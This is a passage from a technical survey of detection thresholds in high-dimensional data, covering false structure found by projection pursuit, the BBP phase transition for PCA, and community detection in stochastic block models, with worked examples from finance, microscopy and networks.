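(1/α) × (2/π)/√(1 − t²)

at time t. That is only 64% of the limit at the start, but it passes the limit at about t = 0.77 and keeps rising. No Lipschitz algorithm can therefore produce the perfect split, which fits the shortfall in Stojnic's calculation.

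It is still unknown which shapes exist in noise, whether or not anyone can find them. Montanari and Zhou conjecture a formula for these shapes in their 2024 paper. They also describe in the same paper, independently of Huang and colleagues, the shapes that one family of iterative algorithms can find, and they expect that no efficient algorithm can do better.

Huang and colleagues conclude that a projection suggests real structure exactly when its shape lies outside the attainable set. If the shape lies inside, the same kind of search could have produced it from noise, however unlike a bell curve it looks. A shape inside the set can still come from real structure, for example two weakly separated groups, but the analyst then needs other evidence, such as the projections of new points onto the same direction. The criterion also assumes a round noise cloud and a search whose result changes smoothly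 with the data, so the theorem does not cover a method whose answer jumps after a tiny change in one measurement.

### Searching fewer directions

An analyst can reduce the illusion by searching fewer dimensions, for example by allowing only directions that combine a few measurements. Bickel and colleagues proved that if the number of measurements used is negligible compared with the number of points, all such projections of a large noise cloud are bell-shaped. But even a few measurements can be too many when there are few points. In the simulation by Fan and colleagues, with 60 observations and 6,400 variables, a combination of four variables could imitate a fifth variable.

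Another way is to use knowledge of how the data arose. *Search Dimension in Unlabeled Projection Pursuit* (Grozavescu and Girolami, 2026) studies measurements that depend on a hidden state through known equations, as readings from a scientific instrument may. The equations imply that the hidden state can affect only r of the N dimensions and that the rest contain pure noise. The hidden state comes from one of two groups, and the task is to find the direction that separates them.

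The search uses a common projection index, the excess kurtosis, which is the average fourth power of the projections' distances from their mean, divided by the squared variance, minus 3. A bell curve scores 0. Two equal, well-separated groups score below 0, and the minimum, −2, occurs when half the points sit at one value and half at another. The search therefore looks for the projection with the lowest score.

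A search over all N dimensions can fail completely. Grozavescu and Girolami proved that when P is even and at least P − 1 of the dimensions are pure noise, some direction made of noise alone scores exactly −2. As in the construction of Bickel and colleagues, there are enough free dimensions to place every point on one of two values. If r is at most P − 2, this noise direction scores lower than any direction within the r informative dimensions. With fewer noise dimensions, the false minima are shallower, but they still deepen as dimensions are added.

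Restricting the search to the r informative dimensions removes this problem. For two groups that give a negative score, it also doesn't exclude the direction that would be best with unlimited data, because tilting the true direction towards a noise dimension mixes the groups with bell-shaped noise and moves the true score closer to zero. With limited data, the search succeeds if P is large compared with d/κ², apart from logarithmic factors, where d is the number of dimensions searched and κ is the true score. By this estimate, about a hundredth as many points are enough when the search covers 10 dimensions instead of 1,000. If the true pattern has a positive score, the guarantee no longer holds, because noise directions then have the lowest true score.

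An analyst who does not know the informative dimensions can estimate them with PCA and then search within the estimated dimensions. To measure how much knowing these dimensions helps, Grozavescu and Girolami varied the gain, which is how strongly the difference between the groups affects the measurements, and found the smallest gain at which each step came within 15° of the true direction. Their theory predicts that this smallest gain scales as (N/P)^(1/4) for PCA and as (d/P)^(1/8) for the search within known dimensions. For a fixed d, the ratio of the search's smallest gain to PCA's should therefore scale as (P/N²)^(1/8). The table shows four of their eleven settings.

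| Dimensions N | Points P | Gain needed by PCA | Gain needed by the restricted search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 4,096 | 2.20 | 0.92 |
| 256 | 4,096 | 1.24 | 0.91 |
| 128 | 16,384 | 0.66 | 0.82 |
| 32 | 262,144 | 0.22 | 0.49 |

In the first row, an analyst who knows the right dimensions can find a pattern less than half as strong as would otherwise be needed. In the last row, PCA finds those dimensions at gains where the search within them still fails, so knowing them in advance helps little. Across all eleven settings, which span five orders of magnitude in P/N², the ratio grew with an exponent of 0.156 (95% confidence interval 0.118 to 0.174), consistent with the predicted 0.125.

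The theory predicted the effect of d, the number of searched dimensions, less accurately. When Grozavescu and Girolami raised d from 2 to 32, the required gain grew as about d^0.325 instead of the predicted d^0.125. Doubling d therefore raised the required gain by about 25%, not 9%. A logarithm or a straight line fitted these results about as well as a power law, so the form of the dependence is unknown. The value of P at which the two methods need equal gains also varied too much to be a safe rule of thumb. It was near 0.6 N² in the basic experiment, moved between 0.3 N² and 1.2 N² with the required accuracy, and fell to 0.006 N² when the difference between the groups was the strongest pattern in the data.

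Held-out data cannot replace restricting the search. Grozavescu and Girolami split their data, searched one part for candidate directions and scored the candidates on the other. With 800 held-out points, a false candidate could still outscore the true direction by chance. With 12,800, the true direction scored highest, but the unrestricted search had never found it. Doubling the number of points in the split experiments improved the restricted search but left the direction found by the unrestricted search largely unchanged.

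## How much data it takes to find one hidden direction

Suppose a cloud of points has real structure in one direction, along which the points spread out more than along any other. An analyst who doesn't know this direction runs PCA. The first principal component is unrelated to the true direction until α, the number of points per dimension, passes a sharp threshold, after which it begins to align with that direction. Grozavescu and Girolami's rule that the weakest pattern PCA can find scales as (N/P)^(1/4) is one instance of this threshold.

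To study it, theorists plant a direction in noise. Each data point is

xᵢ = zᵢ + √β gᵢ u,

where u is an arrow of length 1, zᵢ is noise with variance 1 in every dimension, and gᵢ is a separate draw from the standard bell curve. The variance is then 1 + β along u and 1 in every direction at right angles to it. With β = 1, the hidden direction has twice the variance of the others. Statisticians call this the spiked covariance model.

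### The band of noise eigenvalues

The variances along the principal components are the eigenvalues of the sample covariance matrix, the table of all variances and covariances in the data. In pure noise every true eigenvalue is 1, but the measured ones spread over a band from

λ₋ = (1 − 1/√α)² to λ₊ = (1 + 1/√α)².

When P and N are large, a histogram of them follows the Marchenko-Pastur distribution, whose density for α of at least 1 is

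α √((λ₊ − λ)(λ − λ₋)) / (2πλ).

At α = 2 the band runs from 0.09 to 2.91, and even at α = 100 it runs from 0.81 to 1.21. If there are fewer points than dimensions (α < 1), the points have no variance in some directions, so a fraction 1 − α of the eigenvalues is exactly zero and the rest fill the band.

Near the upper edge, the density of eigenvalues falls to zero as the square root of the distance to the edge, so the end of the band contains few eigenvalues. This thinning determines where the threshold lies and how the hidden direction emerges above it.

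### The threshold

Bandeira and colleagues give a short derivation. Let λ₁, …, λ_N be the eigenvalues of the noise alone. Adding the extra variance along u creates an eigenvalue λ outside the band if

(1/N) Σᵢ λᵢ/(λ − λᵢ) = 1/β.

The factor 1/N appears because u has no special relation to the noise, so its squared component along each of the noise's principal components is about 1/N. The left side is small when λ is far above the band and grows as λ comes down towards it. It doesn't grow without limit, though, because so few eigenvalues lie near the edge. At the edge itself it reaches √α. The equation therefore has a solution above the band only if 1/β is less than √α, which means

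α > 1/β².

This is the Baik-Ben Arous-Péché (BBP) transition, which takes its name from Baik, Ben Arous and Péché (2005), in *Phase transition of the largest eigenvalue for non-null complex sample covariance matrices*. Their proof covered complex-valued data, and Baik and Silverstein extended the result to real data a year later. As Li (2025), in *The Algorithmic Phase Transition in Correlated Spiked Models*, states it, below the threshold the top eigenvalue stays at the noise edge and the first component is asymptotically at right angles to u. Above the threshold the top eigenvalue settles at

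(1 + β)(1 + 1/(αβ)),

and the first component has a squared overlap with u of

(1 − 1/(αβ²)) / (1 + 1/(αβ)),

a formula that *A Guide for Sparse PCA* credits to Johnstone and Lu.

With β = 1 and α = 2, for example 2,000 points in 1,000 dimensions, the top eigenvalue is 2 × 1.5 = 3.00 and the noise edge is 2.91. The squared overlap is 0.5/1.5 = 1/3, so the first component is about 55° away from the true direction. If β is 0.5, the threshold is 4 points per dimension. At α = 2, the top eigenvalue is then 2.91, as in pure noise, and the first component carries no information about u.

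Bandeira and colleagues show both outcomes in simulations with 1,000 points in 500 dimensions. With β = 1.5, one eigenvalue stood clearly apart from the band. It was well above the true value of 2.5, and the formula gives 3.33. With β = 0.5, the histogram of eigenvalues looked the same as for pure noise.

Getting a good estimate takes considerably more data than passing the threshold. Solving the overlap formula for α gives these requirements:

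| Extra variance β | Points per dimension at the threshold | For an overlap of 0.71 (45°) | For an overlap of 0.9 (26°) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | 1 | 3.4 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 9.5 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 10 | 30 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 210 | 570 |

For 100 patients with 30,000 gene measurements each, α is 1/300 and β has to exceed 17.3. Small coordinated effects on many genes can add up to a β this large, because β measures the variance of a combination of genes. For example, a hidden factor that acts on 3,000 genes together and adds only 1% to the variance of each has β = 30. The analyst could tell that some factor exists, but the squared overlap would be only 0.06, so the weights PCA gives the genes would be mostly noise.

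### Retarded learning

Physicists found the transition before statisticians did. In *Discontinuous BBP transitions* (2026), Bocchi, Biroli and colleagues trace it to Edwards and Jones's 1976 work on disordered magnets and, for unsupervised learning, to Watkin and Nadal in 1994. Biehl and Mietzner studied the same problem in 1993 and 1994. Physicists called the effect "retarded learning". In *Phase transitions in optimal unsupervised learning* (1998), Buhot and Gordon describe it as a critical number of examples per dimension below which learning the special direction is impossible.

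The delay comes from a symmetry. If the projections on u have mean zero and are equally likely to fall on either side, u and −u fit the data equally well, and averaging the points doesn't reveal the direction. If the cloud's centre is shifted by B along u, averaging reveals the direction from the start. The formulas in Copelli and Van den Broeck's *Unsupervised learning of binary vectors* imply that the squared overlap of the Hebbian direction in this case is αB²/(1 + αB²), which has no threshold. At α = 2, a shift of half a standard deviation gives a squared overlap of 1/3, as much as PCA gets from doubling the variance. Adding even a small shift to a change in variance removes the sharp transition, although the shift makes little difference once α is well above the threshold.

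Most of this early work used the replica method, so the impossibility still lacked a proof. Herschkowitz and Opper (2001), in *Retarded Learning*, supplied one for every distribution of projections with mean zero. Instead of the overlap, they measured how well a learner predicts each new data point from the earlier ones. They compared the best possible learner with a trivial one that always assumes a round cloud. Their bound implied that, to leading order in N, the best learner does no better than the trivial one as long as

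α ≤ (1 − v)⁻²,

where v is the variance along u. With v = 1 + β this is the familiar 1/β².

They also simulated a hidden direction with half the normal variance, so that β = −0.5 and the threshold is 4. Their learner computed the single most probable direction and predicted as if it were correct. In 100 dimensions, averaged over 50 data sets, its accumulated predictions fell further and further behind those of the trivial learner up to about α = 4. They kept falling behind, more slowly, until α was about 7.5, when the learner started to gain. Between 4 and 7.5 points per dimension, the data contained usable information about the direction, but a learner that treated its best estimate as correct would have predicted better by ignoring that estimate.

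The bound contained a mistake, which Buhot, Gordon and Nadal (2002) corrected in *Rigorous Bounds to Retarded Learning*. The argument depends on a function of the overlap q, whose highest point must lie at q = 0 for learning to be impossible. Herschkowitz and Opper had checked only that the function was higher at q = 0 than at nearby values, but a higher peak can exist farther away. Buhot and colleagues gave an example in which the projections form two humps, centred at −1 and 1, each with a standard deviation of 0.5. The variance is 1.25, so β is 0.25 and the original bound ruled out learning up to α = 16. But a second peak at q = 0.88 becomes higher than the first at α = 4.48, so the proof rules out learning only up to that value. PCA still needs 16 points per dimension because it uses only the variance. Between 4.48 and 16, a method that looks for the two humps might succeed.

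Their most extreme example has projections that take only four exact values, ±0.5 and ±1.4. The variance alone gives a threshold of 2.6, but the peak of the corrected bound jumps from no overlap to perfect overlap at α = 1. This fits Montanari and Zhou's result that no direction through noise can place all the points on a few exact values when α is above 1. Anyone who found such a direction would therefore know it was the right one. The main conclusion of the 2001 paper still holds. Whenever the projections have mean zero, nobody can learn the direction over some range of α above zero.

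### When another method can beat PCA

In *Optimality and Sub-optimality of PCA I*, Perry, Wein and colleagues (2018) considered bell-shaped data with extra variance along a planted direction u (β above 0). They showed that if u can point anywhere, no test can detect it when PCA misses it. The same is true if the analyst knows that all of u's components have the same size and differ only in sign.

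Their proof uses the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the observed data are with a hidden direction and without one. They showed that below the threshold, the average of its square over pure noise stays bounded as N grows. Therefore, any test whose false-alarm rate goes to zero also has a detection rate that goes to zero. This rules out reliable tests, but some tests still do better than guessing. For example, an analyst who knows the noise level exactly can add up the variances in all dimensions. With α = 2 and β = 0.5, a hidden direction raises the total by 0.5 on average, while the total's chance variation is about 1. This is weak evidence, and increasing N and P together doesn't strengthen it.

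Prior knowledge can lower the threshold when the hidden direction has less variance than the others. Copelli and Van den Broeck showed this for a direction whose components are all known to be +1 or −1 before rescaling. When the variance along the hidden direction is 0.40, the knowledge doesn't change the threshold of 1/β² = 2.78 points per dimension. When the variance is 0.22, learning still starts at the ordinary threshold of 1.64, but the overlap suddenly jumps at 1.70. When the variance is 0.15, the overlap jumps at 1.27, before the ordinary threshold of 1.38 is reached. This early jump occurs only when the variance is below about 0.19. The result agrees with Perry and colleagues' finding that an exhaustive method can beat PCA for such directions when β is negative and there are few enough points per dimension.

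The reduction from 1.38 to 1.27 is small, but the knowledge helps more once learning is under way, because there are only 2^N candidate directions and the wrong ones become exponentially unlikely as data accumulate. For β = 1 and 20 points per dimension, PCA's overlap is 0.95, while Copelli and Van den Broeck's formula gives about 0.997 for a typical candidate drawn according to its probability given the data. Drawing such a candidate is usually very hard in practice, because a computer search gets stuck in one of many local optima.

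Sparse directions, which involve only a small share of the measurements, are the other main exception. Li recounts results showing that an exhaustive search over sparse directions can succeed below the BBP threshold, but its running time grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. A large class of efficient algorithms, those based on low-degree polynomials of the data, provably fails there. Perry and colleagues found a way to lower the threshold with little extra computation in a related model, where the data are measurements between pairs of objects and the noise does not follow a bell curve. They apply a suitable function to every entry of the data table before PCA.

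A second data set can help too. Li considers two tables, each with its own hidden direction, where the two directions have a known overlap ρ. A laboratory might measure two groups of patients with different instruments, for example. When the tables have the same size and the same β, his condition for an efficient algorithm to succeed simplifies to

α > 1/(β²(1 + ρ²)).

With β = 0.5 and ρ = 0.8, the requirement falls from 4 points per dimension in each table to 2.4. With ρ = 1 it falls to 2, as expected, because the analyst could then pool the points. Li's algorithm counts closed chains of entries that switch between the two tables and weights each chain by its structure. He also proved that low-degree polynomials fail below this threshold.

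### A direction that appears all at once

In the standard model, the overlap grows from zero as α passes the threshold, so a direction that has just become detectable can be estimated only very poorly. Bocchi and colleagues showed in 2026 that the overlap can instead jump to a large value. Whether it jumps depends on how the density of noise eigenvalues falls to zero at the edge of the noise band, λ₊. At the threshold, the squared overlap depends on the sum of 1/(λ₊ − λᵢ)² over the noise eigenvalues λᵢ. With the usual square-root edge, this sum diverges, so the overlap is zero. If the density falls to zero faster than in proportion to the distance from the edge, the sum stays finite and the overlap starts at a positive value.

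One way to get such a thin edge is to give the data points unequal weights in the covariance matrix. One of their simulations had five dimensions per point and weights ranging from 0 to 1, with few of them near 1. They added a planted direction of adjustable strength to this matrix. Their formulas imply that the squared overlap jumps from 0 to 0.8 at the critical strength. With equal weights, or with enough points per dimension, the transition is gradual, as usual.

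In data of limited size, the thin edge also means that the largest noise eigenvalue typically lies below the theoretical edge. The gap shrinks only as N^(−1/3) in this simulation, compared with N^(−2/3) for an ordinary edge. A planted direction can therefore stand out before it reaches the critical strength, though whether it does varies a lot between data sets. Bocchi and colleagues confirmed this in averages over 10,000 random matrices. For analysts who weight their data points, the infinite-data threshold is a conservative estimate of what PCA can find, but it doesn't reliably predict the result for any one data set.

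### A direction that PCA cannot see

More data help PCA only if the hidden direction changes the variance. In *A solvable high-dimensional model where nonlinear autoencoders learn structure invisible to PCA*, Conde Mendes, Bardone and colleagues (2026) built a model with two hidden directions, u and v. The data have extra variance β along u, as before, but their variance along v is exactly 1, the same as for noise. A point's position along u affects its likely position along v, but the two positions are uncorrelated. For example, points far out on either side of u might tend to lie high on v. The covariance matrix then contains no information about v, so PCA misses it however large α becomes.

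Other methods can find v from the same data. Conde Mendes and colleagues used the replica method and analyzed an iterative algorithm called approximate message passing. They found that both directions become learnable at α = 1/β², the BBP threshold for u. Once an estimate of u has some overlap with the true direction, each point's projection onto the estimate gives some information about its position along v, a little like a noisy label. If the positions along u and v are independent, the projection gives no such information, and their algorithm fails to find v at any fixed number of points per dimension.

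They also tested a very small autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each point to a single number and tries to reconstruct the point from it. A linear autoencoder is equivalent to PCA and finds only u. With a suitable nonlinear function in the middle, the network found both u and v.

The linear network had the lower reconstruction error on held-out data, since PCA gives the best possible reconstruction in squared distance, but it missed half of the structure. An analyst comparing the two networks by this error would have picked the wrong one. Conde Mendes and colleagues suggest judging the networks by a separate task, such as predicting labels that depend on v for a small number of points.

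### Comparing eigenvalues with the noise edge

The theory suggests a simple safeguard for PCA: compute the upper edge of the noise band and trust only the components whose eigenvalues lie above it. In data of limited size the largest noise eigenvalue doesn't sit exactly at the edge. It fluctuates around it according to the Tracy-Widom distribution, a lopsided curve that is the same for all large clouds of independent noise once one rescales it. *Spectral gene set enrichment (SGSE)* gives the scaling, from work by Johnstone. The centre is

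(√(P − 1) + √N)²/P,

and the width is

((√(P − 1) + √N)/P) × (1/√(P − 1) + 1/√N)^(1/3).

Pure noise exceeds the centre by more than 0.98 widths in 5% of data sets. These formulas apply when P is at least N and work well even for quite small tables and noise that isn't bell-shaped.

With 2,000 points in 1,000 dimensions, the centre is 2.91 and the width is 0.014, so the 5% limit is 2.93. The eigenvalue of 3.00 expected for β = 1 is clearly above this limit. With 200 points in 100 dimensions, α is the same, but the limit is 2.97 and the planted eigenvalue varies by more than 0.1 between data sets, so the test will often miss the direction even though α is twice the threshold.

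An eigenvalue that passes the test is still too large as an estimate of the variance. Bandeira and colleagues describe how to correct it by solving the formula for the top eigenvalue for β. At α = 2, an observed eigenvalue of 3.00 gives β = 1, and so a true variance of 2. The direction has no comparable correction, because without prior knowledge about u, the analyst knows only roughly how far off the first component is, and not which way.

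Fresh data can distinguish signal from noise more clearly than the eigenvalue does. New points projected on the first component have variance 1 + β times the squared overlap. For β = 1 and α = 2 this is 1.33, against 1.00 if the original data were pure noise. With 2,000 new points, the chance error in this variance is about 0.04, so the two cases are easy to distinguish. If the analyst has no new points and splits the original 2,000 into two halves instead, PCA has only one point per dimension. That is exactly the threshold for β = 1, so the component it finds will have little overlap with the hidden direction, and the variance of the second half along it will be barely above 1.

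### When the noise is correlated

The edge formula assumes that the noise is independent and equally strong in every dimension. Suppose the measurements come in pairs, such as two neighbouring sensors, whose noise has a correlation of 0.5. All measurements still have variance 1 and there is no special direction, but half the true eigenvalues are 1.5 and half are 0.5. The upper edge of the band at α = 2 then moves from 2.91 to about 3.54. An analyst who used the standard edge would mistake noise for hidden directions, some with larger eigenvalues than the 3.00 of the real hidden direction.

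A permutation test doesn't solve this problem. The usual version, which Bandeira and colleagues describe, shuffles each column of the table separately and keeps the components whose eigenvalues exceed the largest one in the shuffled data. Shuffling also destroys the correlation within the pairs, so the eigenvalues are again compared with an edge near 2.91. The test correctly rejects independence but doesn't show that a few common factors are responsible. If the noise is known, the analyst can whiten the data, which removes the noise's correlations, before running PCA.

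Jeannin, Vallet and colleagues (2026), in *A new approach for estimating the number of spikes*, estimate the edge from the data when the noise is unknown. A few hidden directions affect mainly the largest eigenvalues, so the remaining ones still reflect the noise. They use the averages of the remaining eigenvalues' powers to reconstruct the same averages for the true noise eigenvalues, then compute the edge from these. They prove that this method counts the hidden directions correctly for large data sets. The proof assumes either that the noise is uncorrelated between measurements but differs in strength, or that the correlation between the noise in two measurements depends only on how far apart they are, as in a regular series of sensors. Some such assumption is necessary because any pattern of variances and covariances could otherwise be called noise.

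### Stock returns

Laloux, Cizeau and colleagues (1999), in *Noise Dressing of Financial Correlation Matrices*, applied the noise edge to the daily price changes of 406 companies in the S&P 500 over 1,309 days from 1991 to 1996. Each day is a data point and each company a dimension, so α is 3.22 and the noise edge is 2.43. The largest eigenvalue was 25 times the edge. Its component had roughly equal weights on all the companies, so it represented the market rising and falling as a whole.

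Since the market accounted for about 15% of the total variance, they lowered the noise variance to 0.85 and recomputed the band. Several eigenvalues were still above it. They then fitted the noise variance to the data and got 0.74. At that value, 94% of the eigenvalues followed the Marchenko-Pastur curve, and the remaining 6%, about 24 components, exceeded the edge. They also checked the weights within several components from inside the band, and the histogram of these weights matched the bell curve expected for noise without any adjustment. The result is a warning for investors, because the standard method of building a low-risk portfolio relies on the components with the smallest eigenvalues, all of which lay in the range where noise dominates.

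These 94% are not necessarily noise, because an eigenvalue inside the band shows only that there is too little data to separate that component from noise. At α = 3.22, a hidden direction stays inside the band unless its extra variance is more than 56% of the noise variance, so the band can contain many real but weaker patterns. Kwapień, Drożdż and Oświęcimka (2005), in *The bulk of the stock market correlation matrix is not pure noise*, looked for such patterns using longer and longer series of price changes for 100 large American companies. As the series grew, more and more eigenvalues left the band. Weak hidden directions should produce this result as α passes their thresholds in turn, although long financial series also include changes in the market itself.

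### Electron-microscope spectra with a known answer

Nobody knows the true eigenvalues of real data, so Potapov and Lubk (2019), in *Optimal principal component analysis of STEM XEDS spectrum images*, simulated an object similar to a real sample. The sample was a transistor made of layers of 11 materials, scanned by an electron microscope that recorded an X-ray spectrum at every pixel. They ran the simulation with and without noise so they could compare each component that PCA found with the correct one.

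Initially, only the first PCA component resembled its true counterpart. X-ray counts have stronger noise where the signal is stronger, which violates PCA's assumption of equal noise. The usual remedy, rescaling the data by the expected noise level, also failed because about 99.9% of the entries in the table were zero, too many to estimate the noise level reliably. Merging neighbouring pixels and smoothing the image first made the rescaling work, and at least six components then matched the truth well. The seventh was barely recognisable.

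Potapov and Lubk compared this with the threshold. The smoothed data had 19,920 pixels and 1,200 energy channels, so α was 16.6 and a component needed an extra variance of more than 0.245 times the noise variance to be detectable. The true ratios for the fifth to eighth components were 7.65, 1.43, 0.234 and 0.021. The theory predicts six detectable components, with a seventh just below the threshold, which they regard as good agreement.

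The agreement is less exact than it looks, because smoothing makes the noise in neighbouring pixels similar and so leaves fewer independent data points than pixels, as Potapov and Lubk mention in a footnote. With their noise variance of 28, the edge would be about 44 if the pixels were independent, but the eighth to eleventh components, which had almost no true variance, had measured eigenvalues of 78 to 82. An edge at 82 corresponds to about 2,400 independent pixels, or an α of about 2. That count also fits the sixth component, whose measured eigenvalue was 94. The formula gives 92 with 2,400 pixels but only 71 with 19,920. The smaller count raises the threshold from 0.245 to about 0.7, which the sixth component still passes easily, while the seventh falls far short.

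## Hidden groups in point clouds and networks

Suppose the points come from two equal groups. One is centred at a distance ρ from the origin along an unknown direction u, and the other at the same distance on the opposite side. Each group has a standard deviation of 1 in every dimension. The two centres add ρ² to the variance along u and nothing to the variance in other directions. So β = ρ², and PCA's threshold of 1/β² points per dimension becomes

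α > 1/ρ⁴.

Halving the distance between the groups therefore multiplies the required data by 16. The table's last column gives the share of points that an analyst who already knew u could assign to the right group.

| ρ | Distance between centres | Points per dimension at the threshold | Points sorted correctly if u is known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 256 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 16 | 69% |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 84% |
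| 2 | 4 | 0.06 | 98% |

With ρ = 0.5, PCA needs more than 16 points per dimension to give any information about u, and 36 to come within 45° of it. An analyst who sorted new points into the two groups using an estimate 45° from u would get 64% of them right. When ρ is 1 or less, the histogram along u has only one hump, so the data would not look like two groups even to someone who knew u exactly.

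For 100 patients with 30,000 gene measurements each, ρ has to exceed 4.2, so the centres must be more than 8.3 standard deviations apart. Groups that differ by 0.05 standard deviations in every gene are that far apart.

### Narrow groups

Because PCA uses only the variance, it can do badly when each group is narrower along u than the surrounding noise, with a standard deviation σ below 1. The variance along u is then ρ² + σ², and PCA needs (ρ² + σ² − 1)⁻² points per dimension. If ρ² + σ² equals 1, PCA never finds u, although the projections on u may form two clear humps.

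In *Phase transitions in optimal unsupervised learning*, Buhot and Gordon used the replica method to calculate how well a Bayesian learner would do. The learner is given the shape of the two groups, weights each direction by how probable the data make it, and averages over all directions. For groups as wide as the noise, it does little better than PCA. For narrow groups, its overlap with u can jump as the number of points grows. With ρ = 1.1 and σ = 0.5, the overlap jumps from 0 to 0.90 at 4.07 points per dimension, while PCA needs 4.73 to get any overlap. With ρ = 1.2, the overlap starts to grow at 2.10, as it does for PCA, and then jumps to 0.81 at 2.52. Before that jump, the learner's estimate depends mainly on the variance, and afterward mainly on the two humps.

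The jump occurs because good directions fit well but are rare. In 1,000 dimensions, only about one direction in 10³⁶⁰ has an overlap of 0.9 or more with u. For ρ = 1.1, the good directions form a separate peak of probability once there are 3.79 points per dimension. But until there are 4.07, the useless directions are so numerous that together they carry almost all the probability, so the learner's average contains no information about u.

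Above 4.07 the good directions dominate, so an exhaustive search over all directions would succeed. But up to 4.73, a search that starts from a random direction and improves it step by step gets no useful guidance, because small tilts towards u barely improve the fit.

Buhot and Gordon also calculated that, between 3.79 and 4.07, an analyst who minimised a specially designed energy would find a good direction that the Bayesian learner misses. But Maillard (2026) proves in *Lectures notes on statistical and computational phase transitions in high-dimensional statistics* that no estimate has a smaller mean squared error than the Bayesian average. If we ignore the sign of u, which the data cannot determine, a direction with overlap 0.84, shortened to length 0.84, would have a squared error of 1 − 0.84² = 0.29, while the Bayesian average would have an error of 1. The theorem rules this out if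 the learner's model is correct. Buhot and Gordon warned that their energy might have lower minima that break replica symmetry, and the mistake probably lies there.

### Communities in networks that have none

Networks raise the same problem in a different form. The data consist of nodes and the links between them, and the analyst wants to divide the nodes into communities with many links inside and few between. The usual score for a division is its modularity, which Newman and Girvan introduced in 2004. For a network with L links it is

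M = Σₛ [lₛ/L − (dₛ/2L)²],

where lₛ is the number of links inside community s and dₛ is the sum of its nodes' degrees. (A node's degree is its number of links.) The first term is the share of all links that fall inside the community. The second is roughly the share to expect there if one rewired the links at random and let every node keep its degree. The modularity of a network is the highest score that any division of it can reach. Popular algorithms such as Louvain and Leiden search for a division with a score close to this maximum.

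Early studies found high modularity in metabolic networks and food webs, and some researchers concluded that evolution must favour modular networks. Guimerà, Sales-Pardo and Amaral (2004), in *Modularity from Fluctuations in Random Graphs and Complex Networks*, showed that this reasoning relied on the untested assumption that random networks have low modularity. They took 200 nodes and linked each pair with a probability of 2%, which gives about 400 links and an average degree of 4. A random division into seven communities puts about 8 links inside each. But there are more than 10¹⁵⁰ ways to make seven equal communities, and the best division typically has about 36 links inside each. The best division therefore has 63% of all links inside communities, compared with 14% for a random division, and its modularity is about 0.49.

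Adding nodes does not make this false structure go away if the average number of links per node stays the same. *Modularity and random graphs* (McDiarmid and Skerman, 2025) reports proofs that the modularity of a large random network with average degree c almost certainly lies between 0.668/√c and 3.06/√c. Guimerà and colleagues had estimated that it falls as c^(−2/3), which is slightly too fast. The false structure therefore shrinks as one over the square root of the average degree, just as it does with α in point clouds.

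A high modularity score can also come from regular structure that has nothing to do with communities. A ring of 10,000 nodes, each linked only to its two neighbours, has a modularity of 0.98 by the formula of Guimerà and colleagues.

McDiarmid and Skerman warn against comparing a division found by an algorithm with a random division of the same network. Random divisions have an average modularity slightly below zero, so almost any optimised division would seem significant. The right comparison is with the best division of a random network. For example, a network of 62 dolphins with 159 social ties has a modularity of 0.529. Guimerà and colleagues propose a formula for the modularity of random networks, which they built to match two limiting cases and which agreed well with their simulations. It gives about 0.39 for a network of this size, so chance alone could account for about three quarters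 of the dolphins' modularity.

### When planted communities become detectable

To find out when real communities can be recovered, theorists plant them. In the stochastic block model, each of n nodes belongs to one of K equal groups. Two nodes in the same group have a link with probability c_in/n, and two nodes in different groups with probability c_out/n. Decelle, Krzakala and colleagues (2011), in *Phase transition in the detection of modules in sparse networks*, used the cavity method to show that finding the groups becomes easy when

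|c_in − c_out| > K√c.

For two groups, the difference between c_in and c_out has to exceed 2√c, where c is the average degree. With an average degree of 16 the limit is 8, so the borderline case is c_in = 20 and c_out = 12. Each node then has on average 10 links to its own group and 6 to the other. This preference is just too weak for any method to find the groups, even though it looks strong.

Following the links outwards from a single node shows why. In the borderline network, the correlation between the groups of two linked nodes is (20 − 12)/(20 + 12) = 1/4, and it shrinks by another factor of 4 with every further step. At a distance of r steps there are about 16^r nodes, each with a correlation of (1/4)^r with the starting node. Their combined signal is therefore about 4^r, the same size as the chance variation in a sum over 16^r nodes. If the preference is weaker, the signal from distant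 nodes is too weak to detect above the noise, but if it is stronger, the signal grows faster than the noise and an algorithm can use it. This limit is called the Kesten-Stigum threshold, after two mathematicians who found it while studying branching processes.

With four groups and the same average degree, the difference has to exceed 16. At the threshold, c_in = 28 and c_out = 12, so a node has on average 7 links to its own group and 9 to the other three combined.

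At the threshold, the true division of a network does not have the highest modularity. In the two-group example, the true division has 10/16 of the links inside the groups and scores 0.625 − 0.5 = 0.125. But a random network with an average degree of 16 has divisions that score at least 0.167. McDiarmid and Skerman cite a theorem by Mossel, Neeman and Sly showing that, up to and including the threshold, anything that almost certainly holds for a large random network also holds for one with two planted groups. The planted network therefore also has divisions that score at least 0.167, and an algorithm that maximises modularity would choose one of them over the true division.

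The same theorem shows that no method can reliably tell such a network from a random one, let alone recover its groups. Several teams have proved that recovery better than guessing is possible above the threshold, as *Low-degree lower bounds via almost orthonormal bases* (2025) recounts. *Stochastic block models with many communities and the Kesten–Stigum bound* (Chin, Mossel and colleagues, 2025) shows that efficient recovery above the threshold remains possible even when the number of groups grows with the network.

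### Possible in principle but not in practice

With two groups, a fast algorithm can recover the groups whenever any method can. But with five or more, according to *Slow Beats Fast at the Kesten-Stigum Threshold* (2026), there is a range below the threshold where an exhaustive search over all assignments would recover the groups, but no known algorithm does so in a practical amount of time.

The method of Decelle and colleagues, belief propagation, shows how this gap arises. For every linked pair of nodes i and j, the algorithm estimates the probability that i belongs to each group, calculated as if j were absent. It updates each estimate from those of i's other neighbours and repeats until the estimates stop changing. In the gap, the updates can settle on either of two sets of estimates. One is close to the true groups and explains the network better. The other gives every node an equal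 probability of belonging to each group. All but an exponentially small share of starting points lead to the second set, so the algorithm finds the true groups only if it starts near them. Narrow clusters in a point cloud cause the same problem.

Decelle and colleagues thought the gap was too small to appear in realistic networks where nodes are more likely to link to members of their own group, but it may be wide when there are many groups. McDiarmid and Skerman cite an impossibility proof that covers differences between c_in and c_out of up to 83% of K√c for 5 groups, but only up to 30% for 100 groups.

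Clusters in point clouds show a similar gap. Carpentier and Verzelen (2026), in *The low-degree sample complexity of clustering Gaussian mixtures*, summarise what is known about K round groups of comparable size. Let Δ be the distance between the two closest centres. Ignoring constant factors, an exact K-means search succeeds once Δ² exceeds the larger of

√(NK ln K/P) and ln K.

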